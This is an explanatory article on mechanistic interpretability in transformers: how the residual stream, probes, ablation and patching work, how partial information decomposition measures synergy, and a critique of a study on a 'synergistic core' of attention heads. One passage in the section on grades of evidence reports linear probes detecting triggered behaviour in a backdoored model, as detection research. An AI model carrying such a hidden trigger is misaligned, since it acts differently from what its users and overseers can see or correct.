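# Finding synergistic and compressed information inside transformers with mechanistic interpretability

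## How a transformer condenses information, and what it means to use it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network to explain how it produces its output. Today they mainly study the transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer reads a text and predicts the next word from a single vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so whatever matters in a long text has to reach that vector in condensed form. Researchers have several ways to find condensed information inside a model. It is harder to show that the model uses this information to work out an answer, and many disagreements in the field are about what evidence would show this.

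### One sentence through a transformer

A model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses this example and traces how two fairly small models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete such sentences.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The name "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea".) Suppose for simplicity that each word here is one token. The model looks up a starting vector for each, which gives five vectors at five positions. From then on every position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding to it:

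vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Ignoring some rescaling between steps, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it when it adds a result back.

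Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers write to the stream at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their streams, and adds the transformed result to the current position's stream. A layer has many heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Only attention connects positions, so anything the vector at "by" contains about Beats Music must have arrived through an attention head.

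After the last layer, the model takes the vector at "by" and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries in these two models, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

Geva and colleagues found three steps in how a transformer completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLP layers add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last token of the subject. Attention heads carry the relation, "is owned by", to the final position, "by". Heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation from the vector at "Music" and write it to the final position. To test this, they blocked attention from the final position to the subject tokens, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention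 to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. They found the extraction step in about 70% of the predictions.

Five terms are needed to discuss results like these.

- A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the vectors it computes on a given input). Example: the vector at "Music" might have a large component along a "technology company" direction.
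- A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Example: on the sequence A B C A B, one head copies each token's identity to the next position, and a later head uses that copy to find what followed B the first time, so the model predicts C.
- A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Example: a classifier that takes the vector at "Music" and predicts whether the subject is a company.
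- Ablation removes a component's or direction's contribution to see what changes. Example: set one head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measure how far the probability of "Apple" drops.
- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Example: swap the vector at "Music" for the one at "YouTube" in a sentence about YouTube, and check whether "Google" becomes likelier. If the researcher has a hypothesis about which variable the vector encodes, and predicts the new output from it, this is an interchange intervention.

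Papers define "feature" differently. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) introduced features as directions, meaning linear combinations of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word for structures that are also causally relevant to the concept in question. The stricter definition is reasonable, but it requires an experiment to establish causal relevance before a structure can be called a feature, while the looser one leaves open whether a feature is causally relevant.

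### Three things "compressed" can mean

People use "compressed" for at least three different arrangements, and a method that finds one can miss the others.

One position can gather information from many tokens. The vector at "Music" is a small example, since this is the only position in the subject from which attention can reach all of the subject's tokens. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to such vectors in the upper layers and looked at the 50 top-scoring words. Close to half were associated with the subject; for "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For the plain average of the subject's starting vectors, the share was about 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Much of the difference is knowledge that the MLP layers added from their weights, so the vector partly condenses the text and partly adds to it.

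Many features can also share one vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions could already have written to the stream. A model can fit this much in through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This makes single neurons hard to interpret. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

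The third arrangement spreads one quantity over several components. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes how several heads add to the scores of candidate answers, with the model's choice depending on the total. Some of these are "subject heads", which extract attributes of a subject whichever attribute the sentence is about. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject heads still contribute noticeably to the score for "basketball". How widely a quantity is spread varies a lot. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) removed attention heads from three mid-sized models. One head accounted for most of the damage to arithmetic in Qwen, while answering questions about digits in Llama depended on a group of five.

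### Synergy is a separate matter

Synergy is information about a target that is available only from several sources taken together. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, illustrate it with the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. If the bits are fair coin flips, learning one of them still leaves even odds on the answer, because the answer then depends entirely on the other. Each bit alone therefore carries no information about the answer, but together they carry one bit, all of it synergistic. If each source were instead a copy of the answer, all of the information would be redundant, because either source would be enough. Unique information is available from one source alone and not from the other. Williams and Beer's method, partial information decomposition, measures how much of the information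 is of each kind.

Information can be synergistic without being compressed, and the reverse. The two bits of the exclusive-or are no shorter than what they encode, while a vector that condenses a whole paragraph may be fully readable from one position. Spreading a quantity over several components also doesn't by itself make it synergistic. For example, three heads that each write the same score for "Apple" are redundant.

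Synergy also depends on the choice of sources. Suppose two heads write one bit each, and a later MLP layer computes their exclusive-or and writes the result along a separate direction. The result is synergistic if the two heads are the sources, but if the source is the MLP layer's output, the result is available from that output alone. Researchers who claim synergy therefore need to name the sources and the target, but often they don't. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that interpretability researchers use the word "synergy" for interactions between heads, circuits that span several layers, and superposition. They also note that redundant information survives the loss of a component, while the failure of a single source can destroy synergistic information.

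### Five grades of evidence

Suppose a researcher has found what looks like a summary representation, an internal state that condenses information into a form later parts of the model could use. Whether they do use it is a further question, and the usual experiments bear on it to very different degrees. Quirke arranges tests of attention heads as a ladder on which passing one rung does not guarantee the next. Barez and colleagues judge causal claims by whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific. For condensed information, five grades are useful:

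1. Decodability: an outside method can recover the information from the activation.
2. Causal effect: changing the representation changes the output.
3. Necessity: removing it damages the task.
4. Specificity: the effect comes from this representation, and not from something that merely correlates with it.
5. Downstream use: later components read the representation in the way the explanation claims.

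The order is roughly by difficulty, but it isn't a strict hierarchy. A representation can have a causal effect when changed and still be unnecessary because the model has a second copy.

Even an accurate probe shows only that a property can be decoded from a model's activations, not that the model uses it. Researchers record activations at some layer and fit a classifier to them, so nothing after that layer affects the result. If two models have identical layers up to the twentieth, but only one uses the property in its later layers, a probe at layer twenty will be equally accurate on both.

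A probe can also succeed without showing that the information is "there". It may pick up a correlate. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), for example, a probe for grammatical category may succeed by detecting the identity of the word, which largely determines the category. The probe may also compute the information itself. If a vector stores two bits along separate directions, a probe with a hidden layer can learn to output their exclusive-or with perfect accuracy, even if the model never combined them. A linear probe can't do this, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the probe learns randomly assigned labels. The gap between its accuracy on the real and random tasks shows how much of its success is due to the representation. These precautions make a decodability result more trustworthy, but they don't show that the model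 uses the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes the two in causal terms, with decodability as an association and control over the output as the effect of an intervention.

An association is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, even when the mechanism is unknown. Barez and colleagues report that linear probes detected triggered behaviour in a model with a hidden backdoor almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a standard measure of how well a detector separates two classes) above 99%.

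Showing that a model uses information, and not just that a probe can decode it, requires an intervention. One approach is to subtract the activation's component along the probe's direction. If the model then does worse at its task, that is evidence that the information was necessary, provided the subtraction didn't damage other information. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere in the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same difficulty with attention heads. When two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect.

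Apparently strong cases tend to fail on specificity. In Quirke's main example, the model Qwen2.5-7B answers questions that add or subtract clock times. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, a factor of about 6.5 in probability. The largest drop on any other kind of prompt was 0.486, a factor of 1.6. Task information could be decoded from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head carries the instruction to add or subtract. Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But an activation from a control prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by even more, 1.338. The transplant had carried over general context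 from the other prompt, and the result is not evidence that it carried addition in particular. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a similar failure in Qwen3-8B, where an interchange effect was statistically clear but fell short of the standard for specificity by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in image networks detect curves, and one of them concerned how neurons in the next layers use these detectors. Those later neurons respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and their weights combine the curve detectors as one would expect for such shapes. This kind of argument is hard to make in a language model, where hundreds of components may read from the same residual stream. It requires specifying which components read a vector and what they extract from it. In the explanation of the Beats Music sentence, upper-layer heads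 working at "by" read the vector at "Music" and extract the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking attention along that route supports the claim about which components read the vector. As for what they extract, Geva and colleagues found that the heads' weights often encode a mapping from subjects to attributes. This is good evidence of use, but only for a one-step lookup and only on sentences that the models already completed correctly.

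## Measuring synergy with partial information decomposition

To put a number on synergy, researchers start from mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy. If a variable Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the entropy of Y minus the average entropy that remains for someone who knows X:

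I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and X is a witness's report of it, which is correct 90% of the time. Hearing the report leaves about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, so I(X;Y) is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent, so it detects relationships that a correlation coefficient would miss. With two sources, I(X1,X2;Y) measures what they jointly reveal about Y, but we can't tell from this total whether the sources provide the same information or complement each other.

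### Three equations and four unknowns

The partial information decomposition of Williams and Beer splits the total into redundancy (Red), the unique information of each source (Un1 and Un2) and synergy (Syn):

I(X1,X2;Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn

A source taken alone supplies the redundant part and its own unique part:

I(X1;Y) = Red + Un1

I(X2;Y) = Red + Un2

Anyone who has the joint distribution can compute the left-hand sides. But that makes three equations for four unknowns, and Shannon's information theory has no fourth equation to offer. All it settles is a difference:

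Syn − Red = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y)

So someone has to define one of the four parts, and the other three follow. The difference between synergy and redundancy is fixed, so a definition that overstates redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount.

The simplest definition is minimum mutual information:

Red = min{ I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y) }

The minimum mutual information (MMI) redundancy measure is easy to compute and very common in work on neural networks. But it compares only amounts of information, so two sources that each reveal 1 bit about Y count as fully redundant even if they reveal different things. It also always gives zero unique information to the source with less information about Y.

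Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from what unique information would be good for. If X1 has unique information about Y, there should be some decision in which a person who sees X1 can earn more, on average, than a person who sees X2. Whether such a decision exists depends on how each source relates to Y, and not on how the sources relate to each other. They therefore consider every joint distribution Q that keeps the true distribution of the pair (X1,Y) and of the pair (X2,Y), and let everything else vary:

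Un1 = min over Q of I_Q(X1;Y | X2)

Syn = I(X1,X2;Y) − min over Q of I_Q(X1,X2;Y)

The first line is the least information that X1 could add once X2 is known. The second is the true joint information minus the least joint information compatible with the two pairs. The optimisation is convex, so it is tractable in principle, but *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) describes it as an obstacle to applications and offers an iterative algorithm for it.

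### Three small systems

Both definitions give the same answers, in bits, for these three cases:

| System | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | Redundancy | Unique, each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 are both copies of a fair bit Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X1 + X2 + noise, all independent Gaussians of variance 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 |

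For the exclusive-or, the minimum is zero, so the whole bit is synergy. The fixed-marginals definition gives the same result for a different reason. Three independent coin flips would give the pairs (X1,Y) and (X2,Y) the same distributions, and the sources would then jointly reveal nothing about Y. For the two copies, the pair distributions allow only one joint distribution, and the whole bit is redundant.

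In the Gaussian case, the mutual information between a source and Y is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which knowing the source shrinks the variance of Y. The variance of Y is 3. Knowing X1 reduces it to 2, which gives ½ log₂(3/2), or about 0.29 bits, and X2 gives the same. Knowing both leaves only the noise, with variance 1, which gives ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. Minimum mutual information then assigns 0.29 bits to redundancy and the remaining 0.50 to synergy. In *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, Barrett (2014) proved that for jointly Gaussian variables and a one-dimensional target, every decomposition whose redundant and unique parts depend only on the joint distributions of (X1, Y) and (X2, Y) gives the same answer.

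This is odd, since the sources are independent and the system merely adds them. The redundancy comes from the definition. If we require independent sources to share no information, the redundancy is zero and each source has 0.29 bits of unique information. But the synergy only falls to 0.21 bits, and no decomposition with non-negative parts can make it lower, because synergy minus redundancy is always 0.21 bits.

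Barrett traces the effect to the logarithm. Each source alone reduces the variance of Y by 1, and both together reduce it by 2, so their effects on variance simply add. In bits, however, reducing the variance from 3 to 2 gives 0.29, while reducing it from 2 to 1 gives 0.50. X1 acts as noise when Y is predicted from X2 alone, so X2 becomes more informative about Y once X1 is known.

A synergy score does not by itself show a non-linear interaction. This matters for transformers because their components all add their outputs to the residual stream. Two heads that add independent amounts to the score for "Apple" are synergistic with respect to that score, even though removing both would lower it by exactly the sum of their separate effects. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses decomposition to find repetitive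 steps in a model's written reasoning. It illustrates synergy with a first step that computes 3x, a second that computes 2y, and the answer 3x + 2y. This example fits the definition, but a reader who takes "synergy" to mean that the steps interact would be misled, because the answer is a sum.

### Why no definition has won

The two definitions give different results when the target is the pair of sources. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let Y consist of both. Each source provides 1 bit about Y, and together they provide 2. Minimum mutual information gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The fixed-marginals definition gives only 1 bit of unique information for each source, which better describes two unrelated bits. Williams and Beer's original measure, which takes the minimum separately for each outcome of Y and then averages, also gives 1 bit of redundancy. Critics of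 this result proposed an identity axiom, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two sources when the target is just the two sources together.

The number of definitions has kept growing since then. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 and finds no consensus. The choice of definition affects the measured synergy even in tiny systems. For example, when Y is 1 only if two independent fair bits are both 1, the fixed-marginals definition gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Another definition gives 0.31 bits because it counts only what can be disclosed about Y without revealing anything about either bit alone.

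Some of the properties people want contradict one another, so a better formula can't fully resolve this. Williams and Beer required that the order of the sources not matter, that the redundancy of a single source be its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increase redundancy. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three sources, no measure can satisfy these axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every part non-negative.

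The counterexample uses two independent fair bits X1 and X2, their exclusive-or X3, and a target consisting of all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits of entropy and each pair of sources supplies all of it. Since (X2,X3) determines X1, X1 and that pair share 1 bit about the target. By symmetry, X2 shares 1 bit with (X1,X3), and X3 shares 1 bit with (X1,X2). Any two of the single bits are independent, so by the identity axiom they share no information about the target, and the three shared bits must be separate parts of the decomposition. These parts total 3 bits, but the target has only 2, so some other part must be −1 bit or less.

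Liardi and colleagues fed the known theorems into an automatic theorem prover to find which properties can hold together. With more than two sources, a definition that keeps the basic axioms can't have all three of these properties: its parts are never negative, its results don't change when the outcomes are relabeled, and it assigns zero redundancy to independent sources when the target is just a copy of them. Minimum mutual information lacks the third property. The fixed-marginals definition satisfies more of the listed properties than any other, but it exists only for two sources, and some critics say it also inflates redundancy. Several newer definitions allow negative parts, interpreted as misinformation about the target.

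### Following information from one step to the next

Ordinary decomposition has a single target. If researchers record two units at successive times and treat their joint future as the target, they learn which unit's past the information came from, but not which unit it went to. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to several targets. It decomposes the mutual information between the pair's state at one time and its state at the next. Information can be redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second, or synergistic in the past, and any of the same four in the future, which makes 16 parts. Un1→Un2, for example, is information that only the first unit had and only the second has afterwards. Shannon's theory and ordinary decomposition give 15 equations for the 16 parts,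 so the researcher again has to add a definition, here of redundancy across both sources and targets.

Three toy systems show why the finer division is useful. In the first, the second unit copies the first unit's previous bit. In the second, the first unit becomes the exclusive-or of both units' previous bits. In the third, both units take new random values but still match or differ as they did in the previous step. An older measure, the total information minus the information each unit carries about its own future, gives exactly 1 bit for all three. The new method assigns that bit to Un1→Un2 for the copying system, Syn→Un1 for the exclusive-or system and Syn→Syn for the system that preserves matching.

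Mediano and colleagues also applied this distinction to recordings of 40 people watching the film *Fantasia*. Breathing predicted later heartbeats better than heartbeats predicted later breathing. Using the decomposition, they attributed this difference mainly to synergy between the two and found no significant difference in transfer itself, although the asymmetry would normally be described as a transfer of information from breath to heart.

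The problem of copied pairs is worse here because the target is always a pair. Suppose two units each keep their own random bit from one step to the next and never influence each other. The natural answer is 1 bit of Un1→Un1 and 1 bit of Un2→Un2. Minimum mutual information gives those, but also 2 bits of Syn→Syn and 1 bit each of Red→Syn and Syn→Red, with −1 bit in each of four other parts to bring the total to 2. Gaussian units with independent memories behave the same way. A high Syn→Syn score under this definition may therefore reflect only each unit's dependence on its own past. Barrett's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only one-dimensional targets. Even so, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses minimum mutual information for its two-component decomposition, and so does the study of attention heads that Riedl and Rosas treat as their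 main example from inside language models.

Mediano and colleagues name some of their modes "upward causation" and "downward causation", but the method needs only a joint distribution. If researchers got that distribution by just observing the system, the decomposition describes how well the system's past predicts its future. A causal interpretation requires a distribution obtained by intervening on the system. The method also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. A transformer violates this assumption if the recorded units are a few heads observed from token to token, because attention can use information from any earlier position.

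### From two sources to a whole model

Partial information decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five, and nearly 8 million for six. These counts follow the Dedekind numbers, which grow faster than exponentially. The integrated version squares the counts, so three units followed over time produce 324 parts. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) defines this version for any number of sources and targets. A single layer of a language model can have dozens of attention heads, which is too many to decompose in full.

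Estimation is difficult even with two sources. If a vector has 4,096 dimensions and a researcher records only whether each is positive or negative, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states. In a realistic sample, almost every state occurs at most once, so each observed state seems to predict its outcome perfectly, and a naive estimate of mutual information is too high. The bias is typically worst for the two sources taken jointly, because together they have more states. Synergy is calculated by subtracting the other parts from the joint estimate, so errors in that estimate carry over to it. Riedl and Rosas therefore ask researchers to report bias-corrected values and compare them with suitable randomised data.

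Studies that apply the method to large models therefore usually simplify the variables first. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied how 26 models combine images with text. They averaged all image embeddings into one vector and all text embeddings into another, used only multiple-choice questions so that the target had at most four values, and trained neural networks to approximate the fixed-marginals optimisation. On two of their four benchmarks, the models relied heavily on synergy between image and text. On the other two, one of which tests medical knowledge, synergy was much lower and the models relied more on information from the text alone. The result is plausible and the measure has a clear rationale, but averaging the embeddings may remove information about where objects are in the image. Halder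 and colleagues sorted the embeddings of reasoning steps into discrete categories. The study of attention heads reduced each head's output at each token to its length, which discards its direction. *DIPHINE* (2026) instead trains a neural estimator for the 16 integrated parts, so its results depend on the quality of the estimator.

Researchers usually handle many sources by computing the decomposition for pairs and averaging the results. This misses any synergy that needs three sources at once. For example, if Y is 1 only when an odd number of three random bits are 1, no pair of bits gives any information about Y, so all pairwise scores are zero.

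Another common shortcut is the O-information, a single number for n variables taken together:

Ω = (n − 2) H(all) + Σ [ H(Xi) − H(all except Xi) ]

O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. With the target counted as a third variable, it is −1 for the exclusive-or and +1 for the two copies. It can be computed from entropies alone, without defining redundancy, but it gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. In an example from Bertschinger and colleagues, the sources share one bit of the target and produce another by exclusive-or. This system has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, so its O-information is zero, the same as for three independent coin flips.

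### Should claims of emergence rest on this?

People call an AI system emergent when the whole seems to do more than its parts, whether those parts are attention heads, AI agents in a team, or a person and a chatbot. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a shared criterion, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Where a full decomposition is infeasible, they want researchers to use simpler tests and interpret them as partial views of the decomposition's four parts.

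One such test takes a summary V of the whole system, such as a group's total error, and asks whether its present value predicts its future better than the parts do separately:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xk now; V later)

A positive Ψ is evidence of emergence, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive because the sum can subtract the same redundant information once for every part.

Riedl applied this test to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed an integer, the sum had to match a hidden number, and the group heard only "too high" or "too low". The scores were significantly positive. But the outcome was a sum of the agents' numbers and, as with the noisy Gaussians, sums produce synergy even when the agents ignore one another. A positive score alone therefore does not show coordination, though Riedl's comparisons with several null models help address this. Consistent with this, groups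 without special instructions had strong synergy but little alignment. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did.

The same gap between synergy and interaction appears in Riedl and Rosas's human-AI example. People who worked with an AI improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, and they conclude that the gain must be synergistic. They add that the mechanism was additive, and that an AI merely prompting a person to recall something counts as synergy by definition. This is consistent, but it makes the criterion easy to meet. The criterion would be more convincing as a minimum requirement, as they word it, than as confirmation of emergence, as they sometimes use it.

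Riedl and Rosas concede much of this. Researchers must choose the parts, the target, the timescale and the measure of redundancy, they write, and every claim is relative to those choices. They warn that synergy in a system's behaviour does not establish a mechanism that combines several components, and that synergy in observed data does not justify a causal interpretation. To support causal claims, they recommend interventions such as ablating heads or randomly assigning different prompts. They also ask researchers to use a second definition of redundancy that could give a different result, and to test their software on small systems with known answers before trusting it on a model. These systems include the exclusive-or and the pair of independent bits. For the pair, minimum mutual information and the fixed-marginals definition give synergy values that differ by a full bit.

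## Synergy between attention heads in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated information decomposition to the attention heads of several language models. It concludes that the middle layers form a "synergistic core" that integrates information, that this core develops during training, and that the models' performance depends on it. Riedl and Rosas use this study of attention heads as their main example (Rosas is an author of both papers). The experiments give fairly good evidence that the heads in this core affect performance, but it is much less clear that they do so because they are synergistic.

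### How the ranking works

The procedure follows a study of the human brain, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022) by Luppi and colleagues. For a language model, it has five steps:

1. Give the model about sixty prompts in six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social understanding. One prompt asks for a correction of "He go to school every day", another for a sport that people could play on Mars.
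2. Let the model write 100 tokens in response to each prompt, and record a single number for each head at each token.
3. Take two heads at a time, and decompose the information that their two numbers at one token carry about their two numbers at the next. Keep only 2 of the 16 parts, Syn→Syn as the measure of synergy and Red→Red as the measure of redundancy.
4. Average both scores over the prompts and over all the pairs that include a given head.
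5. Rank the heads by synergy, rank them again by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

The number recorded in step 2 is the length, or L2 norm, of the vector that the head computes:

a(h,t) = ‖ softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V ‖₂

The softmax term gives the head's attention weights at token t, and V contains the vectors that the head averages using those weights. In a model with 500 heads, a head with the 480th-lowest synergy and the 100th-lowest redundancy gets a final score of 480 − 100 = 380. These scores are relative, so even a model with hardly any synergy has a most synergistic quarter of heads.

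Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the heads of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also ranked the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. In all these models, the average score is low in the early layers, peaks in the middle and falls again towards the end. In Pythia-1B, a small model with public snapshots from throughout training, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually.

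The Pythia result rules out the transformer architecture alone as the cause of the core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that the core may be a marker of learned competence or intelligence. That doesn't follow, because almost everything measurable inside a model changes as it learns.

Luppi and colleagues found high synergy in brain networks associated with complex thought, and redundancy in regions that handle sensation and movement. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare a language model's early layers to sensory regions, its middle layers to association cortex and its late layers to motor regions. They also build networks from the pairwise synergy and redundancy scores, with heads as nodes. The synergy network has higher global efficiency, meaning that short, strong paths connect its nodes, while the redundancy network divides more clearly into clusters. Luppi and colleagues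 found the same contrast in the brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Luppi, think brains and language models independently converged on a fundamental principle of computation.

### What else could produce it

The length of a head's output doesn't reflect its direction, so a head that writes "Apple" at one token and "Google" at the next may get the same number both times. The formula also uses the vector's length before the head's output matrix transforms it, so the number only roughly indicates how much the head adds to the residual stream. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture the information a head encodes.

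It also matters which definition of redundancy they used, and the published descriptions disagree. Their methods section gives the original measure of Williams and Beer. Riedl and Rosas write that the study used minimum mutual information. They are probably right. The team used the software of Mediano and colleagues, and the documentation for Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, a function in that software, lists minimum mutual information and a Gaussian estimator as the defaults. With this definition, the redundancy score for heads A and B is the smallest of four quantities, as the documentation for BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.RedundancyphiID*, part of another software package, spells out:

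Red→Red = min{ I(A now; A next), I(A now; B next), I(B now; A next), I(B now; B next) }

Two heads can then get a high synergy score without interacting, like the independent units that each have their own memory. Suppose the heads' lengths are unrelated, but each length has a correlation of 0.8 with its own value at the previous token. The redundancy is zero, and the synergy is 1.47 bits, twice the 0.74 bits that each head carries about its own future. If their lengths rise and fall in exact step, with the same correlation of 0.8 over time, the redundancy is 0.74 bits and the synergy is zero.

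A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic simply because its strength is steady from token to token and doesn't follow the strength of other heads. Such a head may well do something specialised and important without integrating anything. Training could produce more of these heads in the middle layers, which would explain the Pythia result. The same effect could also explain the networks, since heads whose strengths rise and fall together would form clusters of redundancy, while steady, unrelated heads would have high synergy with one another across the whole model.

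A simple way to check this is to pair one head's numbers from one prompt with another head's numbers from a different prompt, which destroys any interaction between the two but preserves each head's own steadiness. If the peak in the middle layers survived, it would not be evidence of integration. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, although Riedl and Rosas ask for this sort of randomised comparison.

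The choice of time step is another difficulty. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that a transformer, unlike a brain, has several possible notions of time, and they chose one generated token as the step. But a head in layer 5 can affect a head in layer 20 while the model processes a single token. Comparing one token with the next doesn't isolate that influence, which is the most direct way for heads in different layers to work together.

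Finally, the scores cover only pairs of heads, and the analysis leaves out the MLP layers, except for the experts in DeepSeek. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list the omission of MLP layers as a limitation, because these layers contain a large share of a model's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge.

### Damaging and retraining the core

To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the most synergistic down, and compared the effect with removal in random order, averaged over five runs. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

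D = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Here p is the intact model's probability for a token x, q is the damaged model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Both probabilities were calculated on text that the intact model had written, so that an early difference between the models could not change the text that followed. In all four models, removing synergistic heads changed the predictions more than removing heads at random.

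A prediction can change without getting worse, so they also measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They added random noise to the query and output weights of a quarter of the heads (in DeepSeek, to all the weights of the selected experts). Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter, less for a random quarter, and least for the most redundant quarter. They interpret the small effect on redundant heads as a sign of robustness, since other heads carry the same information, but the effect would also be small if those heads did little.

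The main weakness of both tests is that a head's rank depends on its depth. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers, so each test compares damage concentrated in the middle of the model with damage spread throughout it. The middle layers may matter for reasons unrelated to synergy. For example, in the prompts about companies and their owners, information moved from the subject to the final position in the middle and upper layers. A better control would compare high-ranked and low-ranked heads within the same layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say only that they chose the random heads regardless of rank, and don't mention matching them by layer.

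The tests don't show what kind of ability the core supports, either. Riedl and Rosas call it causally necessary for "capabilities that demand integration". Showing that would require a task that doesn't demand integration and that the model can still do after the same damage. The noise experiment used only MATH, where a single slip can ruin a long solution, so almost any damage to the model should lower accuracy.

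In the most interesting experiment, they trained parts of a model instead of damaging them. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and updated only half of its attention heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. One version of the experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that score well. After 5,000 steps on the MATH training set, the models with trained synergistic heads did best on the benchmark. The advantage had a Hedges' g of about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. (Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples.)

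The comparison with redundant heads is striking, but the one with random heads is much weaker. With five runs per condition, a rough 95% interval around the Hedges' g of 1.4 extends from about 0 to 2.8. Hedges' g also doesn't measure how many more problems the models solved, because a small gain in accuracy gives a large g when accuracy barely varies between runs. Depth is again a confounder, since training the most synergistic half of the heads largely means training the middle of the model.

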